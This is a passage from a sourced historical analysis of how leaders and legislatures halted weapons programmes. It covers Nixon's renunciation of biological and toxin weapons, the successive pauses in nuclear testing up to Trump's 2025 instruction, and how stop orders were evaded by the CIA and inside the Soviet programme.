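| Option | Who favoured it |
|---|---|
| Keep toxins made by any method | Admiral Thomas Moorer, of the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only chemically made toxins | David Packard, Laird's deputy; DuBridge; Kissinger |
| Renounce all toxins | Elliot Richardson, for the State Department; Gerard Smith, head of the arms control agency; Shakespeare |

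Kissinger was not convinced that toxins had much military use. He was concerned about the chemical arsenal, and warned Nixon that if the United States gave up one chemical weapon that it could make by chemical means, people would ask why it did not give up all the others.

Nixon made the decision on toxins in writing, without a formal meeting of principals like the one in November. Kissinger's memorandum recommended the middle option and included a matching draft order, and Nixon's initials show that he approved it. But someone wrote "Option III" above the initials, in handwriting that the editors of the published record could not identify. On 14 February the White House announced that the United States would renounce all toxins, however they were made. By one account, Kissinger changed his recommendation at the last moment, which would explain why the announcement differed from the memorandum.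 If so, Nixon followed Kissinger's advice and overrode only the Pentagon and DuBridge.

Another account credits an outsider. The introduction to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, says Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man", meaning Meselson. Meselson did have unusual access. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists his January 1970 paper *What Policy for Toxins?* among the articles written for Kissinger. His influence may have been decisive, but the State Department and the arms control agency were already arguing for full renunciation, and the press had taken up the subject. The archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January among its key documents.

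His role suggests that concentrated authority can help restraint because an outsider with a good argument has fewer people to persuade, although the same would be true of an outsider with a good argument for a new weapon.

The toxin decision is a clearer case of a leader overriding objections than the 1969 decision. Nixon gave up toxin weapons entirely, although the Pentagon's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs both wanted to keep some toxin capability. Even so, the foreign policy agencies supported him, and he was giving up only a small stock kept for research. He had also made a public promise in November, and a loophole would have embarrassed him more than it would have embarrassed a committee.

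### What Nixon kept

Comparing the weapons Nixon gave up with those he kept provides the best evidence about the limits of these decisions, because he considered them all within a few months, with the same powers and mostly the same advisers.

| Weapon | What the Joint Chiefs wanted | What Nixon decided |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | To keep them, though Wheeler gave way | Renounced them and ordered the disposal of stocks |
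| Toxins | To keep the right to make them | Renounced them |
| Incapacitating chemicals | Probably to keep the option of using them first | Gave up first use |
| Lethal chemicals | To keep them, including stocks overseas | Kept them for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | To go on using them in Vietnam | Exempted them |

The Joint Chiefs lost on biological weapons and incapacitating chemicals, which mattered least to them. Wheeler said openly that they cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and the country's only incapacitating chemical was too unreliable to use. They won on lethal chemicals, and also on tear gas and herbicides, which were in daily use in Vietnam. Nixon's decision to keep these weapons doesn't prove that he lacked the power to stop them, because he never tried. He told the Council that the United States needed tear gas and would use it.

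An episode from 1967 fits the same pattern. Under President Lyndon Johnson, the Army Chemical Corps and the Joint Chiefs blocked a change in policy on tear gas and herbicides. Nixon later left both out of his renunciation, so on these weapons the military got most of what it wanted from both presidents. We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that Nixon succeeded because he and Kissinger had centralised control and left the military less room to object. Nixon's process might not have overcome the objections that defeated the 1967 change.

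In public, Nixon said he was giving up biological weapons because their effects were massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and because they might cause global epidemics. Tucker rejects both reasons. Trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably. In one series in the Pacific in 1964, a cloud of bacteria 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Also, none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person.

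Ramsden, who had only unclassified evidence, gives most weight to the weapons' limited military use. The Council had concluded that they were suited to striking first but poorly suited to retaliation, the only purpose American policy allowed. This is compatible with Tucker's evidence, because a weapon can kill many people and still be of little use to a country that has promised not to use it first and already has nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Kissinger made the point about nuclear deterrence directly in his paper for Nixon.

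The greater danger for a nuclear power was that other countries would copy the programme. Biological weapons were cheap, and poorer states might have used them to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Tucker thinks Nixon renounced the weapons partly to persuade those states that they had little military value, even though the secret trials had shown otherwise. On this view, the renunciation served American military advantage by discouraging a weapon that would have helped weaker countries more than the United States.

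The last two motives concern the weapons that Nixon kept. Tucker suggests that he may have wanted to deflect criticism of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and to preserve the option to modernise the chemical arsenal. Laird's arguments in the Council support the second motive. If that was the plan, it worked badly; Mauroni, an Air Force specialist sympathetic to keeping such weapons, complains that Congress kept treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and that this hindered chemical modernisation.

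The record doesn't show how Nixon weighed these motives, and he may not have weighed them separately. But they were all reasons to end the programme, which is unusual. The United States had little use for the weapons, its enemies might have found them useful, and giving them up helped to protect weapons that the military valued more. The case is therefore a poor guide to technologies that their owners value. A leader who wanted to stop one of those would face a defence secretary arguing for it and a military that did not give way during the meeting. Nixon's decisions on lethal chemicals and tear gas are closer to that situation, and in both he let the military keep the weapons.

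### Would the programme have ended without him?

The biological programme was in decline before Nixon acted. Laird had halted production, Congress was restricting tests and transport, and many people had lost confidence in the Army's management. If Nixon had done nothing, the programme would most likely have continued on a smaller scale, with little or no production, an ageing stockpile and ongoing offensive research. A collective process might have reached the same decision as Nixon, but probably later.

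Whether a committee would have ended the programme depends on its voting rule. Nearly all the agencies favoured renunciation, so a majority vote would have ended it as surely as Nixon did. But the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile when the meeting began, and Wheeler gave way in front of a president who could ignore him and a defence secretary who had already made up his mind. If the committee had needed unanimity, he might have held out for option two or three. The case therefore supports the view that a lone decider has an advantage over a committee whose members each hold a veto, but not over one that decides by majority.

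Congress could perhaps have ended the programme by refusing to fund it. The letter from Republican senators suggests that this would have had votes, though praising a president's decision is easier than cutting a weapon over the objections of the committee that oversees it. Nixon expected that committee to be hostile. In Moe and Howell's terms, he moved first and left his opponents to find a way to bring the weapons back, which they did not attempt.

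The clearest effect of Nixon's authority was to make the renunciation complete. Laird could stop production, but he couldn't commit the United States to a treaty or speak for the whole government. Congress could restrict tests but was unlikely to settle the status of toxins. Nixon renounced the entire class of weapons within six months of ordering the review, and closed the main loophole, toxins, less than three months later.

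### From an order to a treaty

At first the renunciation was little more than a presidential order, which a successor could have reversed. McRae told the toxin review that by late January 1970 the research programme at Fort Detrick in Maryland had shrunk by about a third and its staff by about 15 per cent. But the government had not yet decided what to do with Pine Bluff.

Nixon's decision became more difficult to reverse after the weapons were destroyed and the plant was converted. The Army destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, and in 1971 the Pentagon handed the Pine Bluff production plant to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which turned it into a centre for research on toxic substances. Wheeler had argued against closing the plant because restarting it would take two or three years. Once the plant was gone, the same delay made it harder to resume the programme, because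 a later president who wanted the weapons would have needed years and a good deal of money to produce any.

The Biological Weapons Convention took longer than Nixon's renunciation, and he did not originate it. Britain had written the draft before he announced his decision. But Kissinger had told him that the United States would have to oppose the British text or seek major changes to it unless the country limited itself to defensive research, so the renunciation was close to a condition of American support. The Soviet Union had wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, but by June 1971, when Ramsden finished his thesis, it had pledged to accept a ban on biological weapons alone. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

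According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Nixon's announcement was supposed to open the way for the Senate to approve the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol, but the Senate approved neither during his first term. One difficulty was that Nixon had exempted tear gas and herbicides, which many countries thought the Protocol covered. In February 1971, Secretary of State Rogers wanted to end all herbicide operations in Vietnam at once. Defense Secretary Laird refused, arguing that this would not make the Senate more likely to ratify the Protocol. The Senate consented to both treaties in December 1974, four months after Nixon resigned.

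The exemption that made the original decision easy for the military to accept also delayed the treaties that would make it permanent. For five years the renunciation rested on presidential policy, and its main protection was the destruction of the stocks. It survived a change of president before the Senate acted, and has remained in place under every president since. However, the CIA kept a small amount of toxin against the policy, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Convention from the start.

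Judgements of the decision's effect abroad differ mostly over how much weight to give that Soviet breach. Ed Regis, whose history of the programme Tucker reviewed, calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because other governments went on building the weapons. Tucker finds this too harsh. He thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had kept its programme and continued to treat them as legitimate. His claim is hard to test, because nobody can count the programmes that governments never started. But Regis sets a demanding standard, since Nixon had told the public that American security did not depend on other countries' good behaviour, and his advisers thought the country could do without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

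## Who imposed the pauses in nuclear testing, and what ended them?

Heads of government ordered most of the pauses in nuclear testing and ended most of those that didn't last. The main exception is the American pause that began in 1992, which Congress imposed against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since. Testing was harder to give up than biological weapons. Nixon's generals could do without biological weapons, but weapons laboratories relied on explosive tests to develop new warheads and check old ones.

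### The first pause, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958, days after Nikita Khrushchev became premier, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the other two were about to begin theirs, so the offer required little sacrifice from Moscow while putting its rivals in an awkward position. They went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September.

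President Dwight Eisenhower had always had the authority to stop American tests, but for years most of his advice on testing came from Lewis Strauss, who opposed a halt and chaired the agency that built the weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower appointed his own science adviser, James Killian, whose committee concluded that a halt would leave the United States ahead. Soviet and Western scientists then met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. On 22 August 1958, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. The Joint Chiefs and Strauss's successor still objected.

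Britain made the same offer. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had resisted a halt until Britain had a working hydrogen bomb and access to American warhead designs, and by that autumn it had both.

All three governments hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union set off two more just after it. All three then stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume and promised only to give notice first. France, which had never promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb two months later.

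Khrushchev ended the pause after nearly three years. In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, he told his weapons scientists that tests would resume. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of others. The first test took place on 1 September, and more than 50 others followed by early November, including the largest explosion ever set off. President John F. Kennedy, whose military advisers had already been pressing him to resume, ordered underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric ones the following April.

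Concentrated authority helped both to start this pause and to end it. Eisenhower overrode his generals to begin it, and Khrushchev resumed testing despite a leading scientist's objections. A Soviet committee might have made the same decision, since the military also wanted to test.

### Kennedy's halt and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A few White House aides had written the speech, and the Pentagon saw it only in the last days before he gave it. The order changed little at first, because the United States had finished its atmospheric series the previous November.

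Kennedy turned the halt into a treaty unusually quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and agreed in less than two weeks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect in October, four months after the speech. By comparison, five years passed between Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and the Senate's approval of a treaty banning them.

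The treaty went through so quickly because it left out underground tests. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both said they wanted to ban those too, but Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow would accept no more than three. The omission also satisfied the Joint Chiefs, who supported the treaty on condition that the government keep up a vigorous underground programme, which it did. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 1,054 US tests between 1945 and 1992. The Nevada site hosted 928 of them, of which only 100 were in the atmosphere.

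So the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of warheads. Like Nixon's exemption for tear gas, the concession made the decision acceptable to the people who could have blocked it. France and China did not sign; France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### Gorbachev's pause, 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev's moratorium covered all Soviet tests, including underground ones, and he maintained it for about 19 months while the United States kept testing. By 1986 Soviet military leaders were publicly acknowledging that it had a drawback. That December he announced that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

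The pause failed to stop American tests, but it may have had other effects. In the summer of 1986, Gorbachev let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the old argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring. Late in his term, Reagan opened talks on verifying two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), both were ratified in 1990. It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed to this, because relations between the two countries were improving anyway.

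The House of Representatives regularly passed limits on nuclear testing in these years, but supporters lacked a majority in the Senate. While Reagan was president, a halt therefore had at least two opponents able to block it, the president and the Senate.

### Moscow and Paris stop

The Congressional Research Service dates the next Soviet moratorium from the last Soviet test, in October 1990. Gorbachev declared it only in October 1991, in the same speech in which he answered Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons. By then, the leader of Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site, in August, after a large protest movement. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, extended the moratorium after the Soviet Union broke up. Because testing had already stopped and the main site was closed, Gorbachev's declaration is a doubtful example of a leader stopping something that would otherwise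 have continued.

President François Mitterrand's decision in April 1992 to suspend French tests is a better example of top-down executive restraint. France had a working test site in the Pacific and a military that wanted to use it, and French presidents decide nuclear policy with very little need for parliament's consent.

### Congress stops American testing

By the summer of 1992 the United States was the only one of these three powers still testing, and its government intended to continue. In June the House voted 237 to 167 to stop testing for a year unless a former Soviet state tested. The White House had objected strongly in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, arguing that underground tests were essential to a credible deterrent and that a moratorium would postpone safety improvements.

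The House had put its moratorium into the annual bill that funded energy and water projects, which also contained the money for nuclear tests. In the Senate, the Appropriations Committee weakened it by letting the president order any test that he certified was for safety. Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, then proposed a tougher replacement with two Democrats, James Exon and the majority leader, George Mitchell. The text of this Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment appears in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992). Its main terms were:

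- There would be no tests at all before 1 July 1993.
- From then until 30 September 1996 the United States could carry out up to 15 tests, and no more than five in the period covered by each annual report.
- Almost all of these had to be safety tests of warheads fitted with modern features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident.
- One test in each period could check a warhead's reliability, if the president certified that this was vital to national security and Congress did not object within 60 days.
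- Britain could carry out one test in each period, which would count towards the American limit.
- After 30 September 1996 there would be no more underground tests.

The amendment also meant that there would be no tests if the president did nothing. Before it could test again, the administration had to give Congress a plan for a worldwide test ban by September 1996 and a schedule of the tests it wanted, and then wait 90 days. But if the president did want to test within the limits, Congress could stop the tests only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

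Senator Bennett Johnston, a Democrat who was managing the bill, argued for testing on safety grounds. He told the Senate that most American warheads lacked modern safety features, and put into the record a Pentagon list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons. None had caused a nuclear explosion, but in several the conventional explosives had gone off. The 15 permitted tests addressed this concern by letting the laboratories install safer designs before the cut-off.

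On 3 August the Senate adopted the amendment by 68 votes to 26. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reports that 17 Republicans joined 51 Democrats in favour, although the White House had threatened a veto and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had called the legislation "irresponsible". Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had said he would vote for it despite some misgivings. Mitchell argued that an American halt would be a fitting response to the French and Russian ones, and would help Yeltsin against Russian military leaders who wanted to rebuild the arsenal.

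The Senate's margin was enough to override a veto, but in late September the House accepted the Senate's version by 224 votes to 151, 26 short of the two thirds needed. If Bush had vetoed the bill and nobody had changed sides, the veto would have stood.

Bush gave way on the testing limits because the same bill funded the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project in Texas, a state he needed in the November election. A senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times that this made a veto politically impossible (*Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*). Bush signed the bill on 2 October and welcomed the collider money in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992). Congress cancelled the collider a year later, but the limits on testing stayed.

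The final law added an exception to the cut-off. The U.S. Code bars the United States from testing after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

Congress therefore stopped a programme that the president, the defence secretary and the weapons laboratories all wanted to continue. No single person could have imposed this halt, though the president could probably have prevented it. He let it through to protect something he wanted more. In Moe and Howell's account of presidential power, the president acts first and Congress struggles to respond. Here Congress acted first, by attaching the halt to a bill that the president could not easily refuse.

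Representative Mike Kopetski, who supported the ban, credited the collapse of the Soviet Union with providing the deciding votes. Testing had continued throughout the 1980s because the House wanted to stop it but the Senate and the president did not.

### What Clinton added

The absolute ban on tests lasted nine months. After July 1993, the law allowed President Bill Clinton to conduct 15 tests, and his administration drew up a plan for nine. The plan was meant to appease members of Congress who opposed indefinite testing, but according to Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993), it strengthened opposition to any testing, and Clinton dropped it.

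On 3 July 1993, President Clinton extended the US testing moratorium until at least September 1994, as long as no other nation tested. In his radio address (White House, 1993), he acknowledged that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but he thought the damage to nonproliferation efforts would outweigh them because other countries would resume testing too. A fact sheet reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls this a "no first test" policy.

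The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests* reported in July 1993 that Clinton would prepare to test and ask Congress for approval if another country broke the moratorium. China tested that October. Clinton told the Energy Department to get ready to test in 1994, but his condition only allowed him to resume testing and didn't oblige him to, and he never gave the order. Instead he renewed the moratorium in March 1994, and in January 1995 he extended it until a test ban treaty took effect.

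Congress and Clinton both deserve credit for the pause in American testing from 1993 to 1996. Congress had set the final date for testing and made resumption slow and unpopular, and Clinton chose not to use any of the 15 tests the law allowed. If he had chosen otherwise, the United States would probably have conducted several more tests, but the law would still have ended them in 1996.

The American law also restrained Britain, which had carried out all its tests in Nevada for three decades. *Bush signs nuclear test moratorium* (Cornwell, 1992) reports that Prime Minister John Major insisted tests had to continue for as long as Britain had nuclear weapons. His view made no difference without a test site. This is a small example of external concentration, in which a foreign legislature controlled something another country's programme needed.

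### Chirac resumes

France's pause ended soon after Mitterrand left office. Jacques Chirac became president in May 1995 and announced on 13 June that France would carry out eight more tests, to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. The first took place in September. There were boycotts of French goods and riots in Tahiti, and Chirac ended the series in January 1996 after six tests.

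Three years earlier, Cornwell had thought that France might find it politically difficult to resume testing. It was difficult, but a newly elected president could still do it within four months of taking office. He didn't need anyone else in France to agree, and neither had Mitterrand when he paused testing.

Chirac had promised from the start that this would be the last series and that France would then sign a complete test ban. He kept that promise after six more explosions, and France ratified the treaty in 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site. His decision was much harder to reverse than Mitterrand's moratorium, which had left the site available to the next president.

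### The treaty that the Senate rejected

Clinton's decisions helped shape the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In August 1995 he backed a ban on even very small nuclear explosions. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* objected that no one could maintain a reliable stockpile without testing, and that he had therefore in effect committed the country to unilateral nuclear disarmament. In 1996 his administration also opposed an attempt by Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid to loosen the approaching cut-off for testing, warning in a letter printed in the Congressional Record that the change could derail the treaty negotiations.

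The negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, and in August 1996 India blocked the text. Supporters of the treaty took it to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and won by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Eight have still not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

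The United States is one of the nine. Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. In *The President's Radio Address*, shortly before the vote, Clinton (1999) argued that stopping other countries' tests was the best way to keep them from acquiring more destructive weapons. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without explosions. On 13 October 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. It needed 67 votes, and only four Republicans supported it.

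The Senate could not stop American nuclear testing in the 1980s because too many people had to agree. In 1999, the same requirement kept it from approving the test ban treaty, which would have made the halt permanent. The halt continued anyway, because the United States had already stopped testing and the vote did not change that.

The 1992 law's ban on American testing had been in force for about 19 months when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which ended the ban under the law's escape clause. Since then the halt has depended on presidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that they have maintained it, including in Trump's 2018 nuclear policy review and Biden's in 2022. George W. Bush opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but did not resume testing.

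The halt was easy to keep partly because Clinton had set up a programme in 1993 called stockpile stewardship, in which the laboratories study ageing warheads with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. This gave the people most likely to demand tests a large and expensive alternative. The government requested $4.2 billion for the main research budget involved for 2026. The programme also seems to have worked. The directors of the three laboratories report on the stockpile every year, and in 2024 the head of the agency that oversees them said there were "no technical reasons" to test. That is strong evidence against the Heritage Foundation's prediction.

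The halt also favours the United States. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, has argued that the country has far more test data and better computers than Russia or China, and that they could use new tests to catch up. Specialists cited in *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed. As with biological weapons, a halt is easier for a country to keep when it gives up less than its rivals do.

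Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz argues in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz* (2022) that the American law also prompted other countries to stop testing, and points out that only North Korea has tested since 1998. But Russia and France had stopped before Congress voted, and their example was one of Mitchell's arguments. China continued until July 1996, nearly four years after the law. The American halt probably did more to make the treaty possible than to start the other pauses.

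### Trump's instruction

In late October 2025 President Donald Trump announced online that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he had ordered. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests warheads, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought he meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the tests under discussion were not nuclear explosions, but in mid-December the Congressional Research Service still could not tell what policy change, if any, would follow.

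President Vladimir Putin had already said Russia would respond in kind if others tested. On 5 November he asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, but said Russia had no plans to test first.

Part of the dispute is about very small explosions. The test ban treaty prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however weak. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia has carried out experiments above that limit, and in February 2026 the American government accused China of a secret explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who directs a group that campaigns for the treaty, said in October that nobody had independently confirmed these charges. The text of his speech, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), adds that international monitoring system data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. If the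 charges are true, the pauses have been less complete than they look, and "on an equal basis" could mean a few tiny explosions rather than a return to the large ones of the Cold War.

Moscow complained again on 24 September 2026, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's opening for signature. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called Trump's October 2025 instruction a direct threat to the moratorium. She also said that Russia still observes its own moratorium, according to a report by the state broadcaster RT, *Захарова* (2026).

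Six days later, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect "decoupled" nuclear tests, in which a large underground chamber muffles the shock (NNSA, 2026). The agency said China had hidden its 2020 test this way.

No American nuclear test had followed Trump's instruction by the autumn of 2026. In September, Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards one that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. His remarks are better evidence of whether the instruction was being carried out than the absence of a test, because the United States plans on needing 24 to 36 months to prepare one. Even an order obeyed at once might not have produced a test before October 2027.

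Much of that time is spent complying with environmental and safety rules, which a president can waive by declaring a national emergency. Congress could still refuse the money. According to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, the administration has also been pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) reports that mid-level American officials have been holding quiet talks on testing too.

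### Comparing the pauses

| Pause | Who decided | Did rivals join? | Length | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, American and British, 1958 | Khrushchev, Eisenhower and Macmillan | Yes, but not France | Almost 3 years | Khrushchev resumed |
| American, atmosphere only, 1963 | Kennedy | Yes, by treaty, but not France or China | 63 years so far | Still in force |
| Soviet, 1985 | Gorbachev | No | About 19 months | The United States kept testing |
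| Soviet, then Russian, 1990 | Gorbachev, then Yeltsin | Yes, over six years | 36 years so far | Still in force, though Washington alleges small tests |
| French, 1992 | Mitterrand | Yes, but not China | Just over 3 years | Chirac resumed |
| American, 1992 | Congress, then Clinton | Yes, but France resumed for a time and China joined in 1996 | 34 years so far | Still in force |

Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the last three are not independent, since all followed the end of the Cold War. They do show that leaders who wanted a pause could usually start one quickly. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Gorbachev and Mitterrand all did so without a vote, and three of them faced known opposition from their own militaries.

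The table gives little support to the idea that a pause imposed by a single leader is bound to be short. Khrushchev and Chirac each ended one on their own authority, as the simple model of a lone successor predicts. But any American president since May 1998 could also have ordered a test without asking Congress to repeal a ban, and none has carried one out. The chance of a new leader reversing a halt seems to have depended on whether the country still gained from it and how much work resuming would take, whereas the model gave every new leader the same chance. Chirac had a site that had been idle for three years and warhead designers waiting to use it, while an American president would need years of preparation and has laboratories that say they don't need the tests.

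The 1992 law is the strongest evidence here against the claim that a halt needs concentrated authority. Majorities in both chambers of Congress stopped a technology that the United States could build, was using and had reason to want, over the objections of the president and the Pentagon. Gorbachev's and Mitterrand's earlier pauses made the vote easier, and a defender of the claim could argue that Congress only finished what they had started. But neither leader had authority over Congress, and Bush still wanted to test after seeing the same pauses.

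## Are a leader's orders to stop obeyed, and do they last?

A leader who halts nuclear tests can expect to hear about violations, because seismometers detect all but the smallest explosions. Laboratory work is easier to hide. After Nixon renounced toxin weapons, CIA officers secretly kept some toxins for five years. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued throughout Gorbachev's time in office, and may have continued after a decree by Boris Yeltsin to end it. Even when subordinates obeyed, the next president often reversed the order. The orders that lasted mostly stopped work that few influential people still wanted.

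### A toxin in a storeroom

The Army destroyed its biological weapons as Nixon had ordered, but the CIA had a small stock of its own. Since 1952 the agency had worked with the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick to develop and store poisons for covert operations. By the late 1960s the project had shrunk to little more than storage. Nixon's decision on toxins, announced on 14 February 1970, required the destruction of all toxin stocks not needed for defensive research.

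The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate investigation, contains a draft memorandum to Richard Helms, the CIA's director. Nathan Gordon, a CIA branch chief, wrote it two days later. Gordon pointed out that the CIA's poisons did not appear on Fort Detrick's inventory, and said a private research centre could take them if Helms wanted to keep them. Nobody signed the draft, and Helms said he never saw it.

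About 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, was kept in a small vault in a CIA building instead of being destroyed. William Colby, who ran the agency by 1975, testified that a middle-grade officer had kept it because it was costly and difficult to extract and there would be no future source. The officer's superior later told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. The officer passed on the order but left out the toxin, which had already been moved. He and a colleague both said they had told nobody above them about it.

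Officials disagreed about what the order had been. Helms and his deputy recalled giving clear instructions to destroy the stockpile. Gordon told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to search out toxins and destroy them. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the order should apparently have reached him through Sidney Gottlieb, who headed the CIA's technical services. Senator Walter Mondale complained that neither the committee nor the CIA could find any document ordering the destruction. Nixon had announced his decision in a press release, but inside the agency the order seems to have been passed on orally, if at all.

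Colby had repeatedly told CIA staff to report questionable past activities, and in April 1975 an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project. The agency searched and found the toxin on 20 May. It told the White House and the Church Committee, which made the matter public at hearings that September.

Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time, and the quantity was tiny compared with the Army's arsenal. Colby also testified that, according to Defense Department records, the Army had destroyed the rest of the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick in 1970. Wampler's account is more serious, because it says the agency kept anthrax as well. But nobody in authority noticed the toxin for five years. The CIA had let only two or three of its officers at a time know about the project, so hardly anyone could have reported a problem.

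Other officials undermined Nixon's renunciation by deceiving the Soviet Union about it. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how they went on after Nixon's announcement in November 1969, using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. From his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not influence Moscow's decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

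### The Soviet programme after 1972

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls this "essentially the opposite" of what Nixon had done. The treaty was no great obstacle because, as Leitenberg notes, the final American and Soviet text left out the on-site verification and the ban on research that were in Britain's draft.

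The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, by Leitenberg's count. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. But the full scale emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

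Brezhnev's government had approved all of this, so it was not disobedience while he was in charge. Obedience became an issue under Gorbachev. By November 1986 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, was discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems". The proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, including plants that could start mass production if war approached. Destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

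Officials who wanted more openness failed to get it. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), which draws on Kremlin papers, reports that two Central Committee staff members then complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" the information.

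On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors confronted the Soviet government with what the first defector had told them. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the military industries, answered Gorbachev's request for an account of the programme. Hoffman considers the answer so selective that it shows Soviet officials lying to their own president.

Sources disagree about how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman finds his role before that date unclear. Leitenberg is certain that he knew about the illegal programme and lied about it to Western leaders, who pressed him or his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. But Leitenberg also says the military habitually lied to Gorbachev, so Gorbachev may have known the programme existed without knowing what it was doing.

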